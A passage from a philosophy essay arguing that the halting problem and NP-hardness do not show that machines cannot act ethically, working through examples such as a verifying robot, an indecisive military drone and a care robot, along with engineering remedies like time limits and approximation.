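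A better objection is that the dilemma makes the right action depend on a fact about the code that the robot may have no way to establish. We don't usually judge people like that. Someone who shoots at the rusty switch has made a terrible mistake, but an understandable one. A decent guard with the suspicious software would refuse to install the engineer's switch and let her go after a reasonable time. The puzzle excludes this option by tying her release to the installation. The theorem shows that a robot can't always know a certain kind of fact, but not that it must know such facts to act well.

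The theorem is still useful because people will want machines that inspect other machines. Englert and colleagues imagine army drones that check the autopilots of car convoys and use deadly force against any that terrorists have tampered with. No such drone could be right about every possible autopilot. They admit that the cases in which it must fail may be rare and contrived, and that "most" programs is surprisingly hard to define when there are infinitely many. They also worry that a government whose weapon had killed the wrong people might call the deaths a provably unavoidable exception. That would be a bad excuse, because the government could have chosen not to send the drone.

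### The drone that might never decide

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) uses the halting problem to argue for a much larger conclusion. The argument covers any explicit ethical machine, in Moor's sense, that has learned its principles from data. His example is a drone on its way to bomb enemy aircraft, with commitments to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. Shortly before the strike, civilians gather near the target, and the drone starts to reconsider. If it never finishes reconsidering, it will carry out the strike despite the civilians, because that was its last decision.

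One could imagine a "Moral Checking Machine" that tells us in advance whether the drone will reach a decision. Passamonti points out that this would be a solution to the halting problem. His argument, slightly tidied, is:

1. A moral agent must reach a decision in every situation, and in time.
2. No machine can determine, for every program and every situation, whether the program will reach a decision.
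3. Therefore nobody can be certain that a machine with learned principles will always reach one.
4. Therefore such a machine is not a moral agent.

The step from 2 to 3 fails. Turing's theorem rules out only a single method that works for *all* programs, so we may still be able to find the answer for a particular one. For example, anyone can prove that a program that counts to ten and then stops will stop.

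The drone's program may well be one that we can prove will stop, even if it uses a neural network. A typical network performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions and then produces its output. A language model does this once for each piece of a word, and engineers normally limit how many pieces it may write. Passamonti thinks learned systems are the worst case because nobody can read what they have learned. We may indeed have no idea what such a system will decide about the civilians, which is a serious worry, but we can still be sure that it will produce an answer, and roughly when.

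There is also a gap between 3 and 4, because the drone may always decide even if nobody can prove that it will. Passamonti concedes that many of its decisions will be computable and that the problem is not knowing in advance which ones, but our uncertainty is not a defect in the drone.

One could defend Passamonti by saying that moral agency requires a guarantee of reaching a decision, but people don't seem to have one either. He writes that a human operator in the same position "would always decide on a new action", even if only to carry on, but he gives no argument for this. People sometimes freeze, faint, or wait for a senior officer who doesn't answer the phone.

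Whether the halting problem applies to people depends on whether a computer could in principle simulate a human brain. If it could, then no general method can determine whether any given person will ever reach a decision, and the argument would show that humans aren't moral agents either. If brains do something that no computer can, humans might escape this conclusion, but somebody would have to show what that something is. Englert and colleagues are careful to make no claim about how well a human guard would do with the switch software, but it is hard to see how she could do better than the robot if she could only work through the code by hand.

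The halting problem also does not seem to explain indecision. Winfield's small robot always finished its calculations on time, yet it often wavered between two "humans" until both were in the hole. Guaranteeing that each calculation will end is easy, but it does not ensure a sensible decision.

### Good enough, and soon enough

Engineers met these limits long before anyone applied them to ethics, and they have several ways to handle them. The simplest is a time limit. If the drone has not reached a decision within two seconds, it aborts the strike. Passamonti's drone kills people because its designers made continuing the default, when they could have made it abort instead. The people who set a timer make a moral decision, even if, as Passamonti might say, the drone does not make one by stopping when time runs out. A time limit works less well where no default is safe, as when a car is already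 skidding.

Another way is to accept an approximate answer. Suppose that a rescue drone has enough battery to hover at ten points out of 200, and should see as many people as possible. Finding the best ten is NP-hard. But the drone can quickly choose the point with the most people in view, then the one that adds the most new people, and so on. Mathematicians have proved that this method always finds at least 63% as many people as the best choice would. (The fair route planner over Oxford had no such guarantee.) Stenseke objects that someone must decide what shortfall is acceptable, and that for some problems, such as his kindergarten, even a guaranteed approximation is impossible in general. A guarantee about the total also does not protect anyone in particular, and the people the drone misses may all live in the same suburb.

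Undecidability concerns arbitrary programs, but buyers can limit which programs they accept. Some restricted programming languages require every loop to run a fixed number of times, so every program finishes. More generally, a buyer can require proof. Englert and colleagues recommend that the makers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software, and a machine-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking such a proof is routine even when finding it was difficult. Under this rule, the suspicious engineer would have to prove that her switch is safe before the railway would accept it. The railway would also reject some harmless software, which is a reasonable tradeoff.

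However, the proof is useful only if the specification is correct, and "never send a train onto a closed track" is far easier to write in a form a computer can check than "do not humiliate him".

The last way is to keep the problem small. With four possible actions, a robot can check all 15 selections and 64 sequences in well under a second. The Andersons' medication reminder had only 225 combinations of differences. Stenseke accepts that his results don't apply to small or well-structured problems, but he warns that a simplified model may leave out what matters. For example, a reminder robot whose three duties don't include respecting the patient's dignity may embarrass her in front of her visitors, even though it calculates quickly and exactly.

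### What the theorems rule out

When the values of plans follow no pattern, no machine can find the best plan in every situation before the situation is over. Nor can any program determine, for every possible piece of software, whether it will misbehave. A manufacturer that claims to have built either is therefore wrong, whatever the product's design.

The theorems don't rule out a robot that behaves as well as a good nurse on the night shift. She doesn't compare a million plans before she acts, and she couldn't verify arbitrary software either. The theorems don't settle whether such a robot would deserve praise or blame. They also give us no reason to hand decisions to robots, since we may prefer to leave a task to a person even if a machine can compute it.

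Computational limits matter least in the cases people find most troubling. When a man has fallen in his bathroom and forbidden the robot to call anyone, the robot has only a few options: ring the nurse anyway, ring his daughter, fetch a towel, or stay and talk to him. Checking every combination and order of these takes 64 milliseconds. The hard part is deciding how much his refusal should count, and a faster computer would not help with that.
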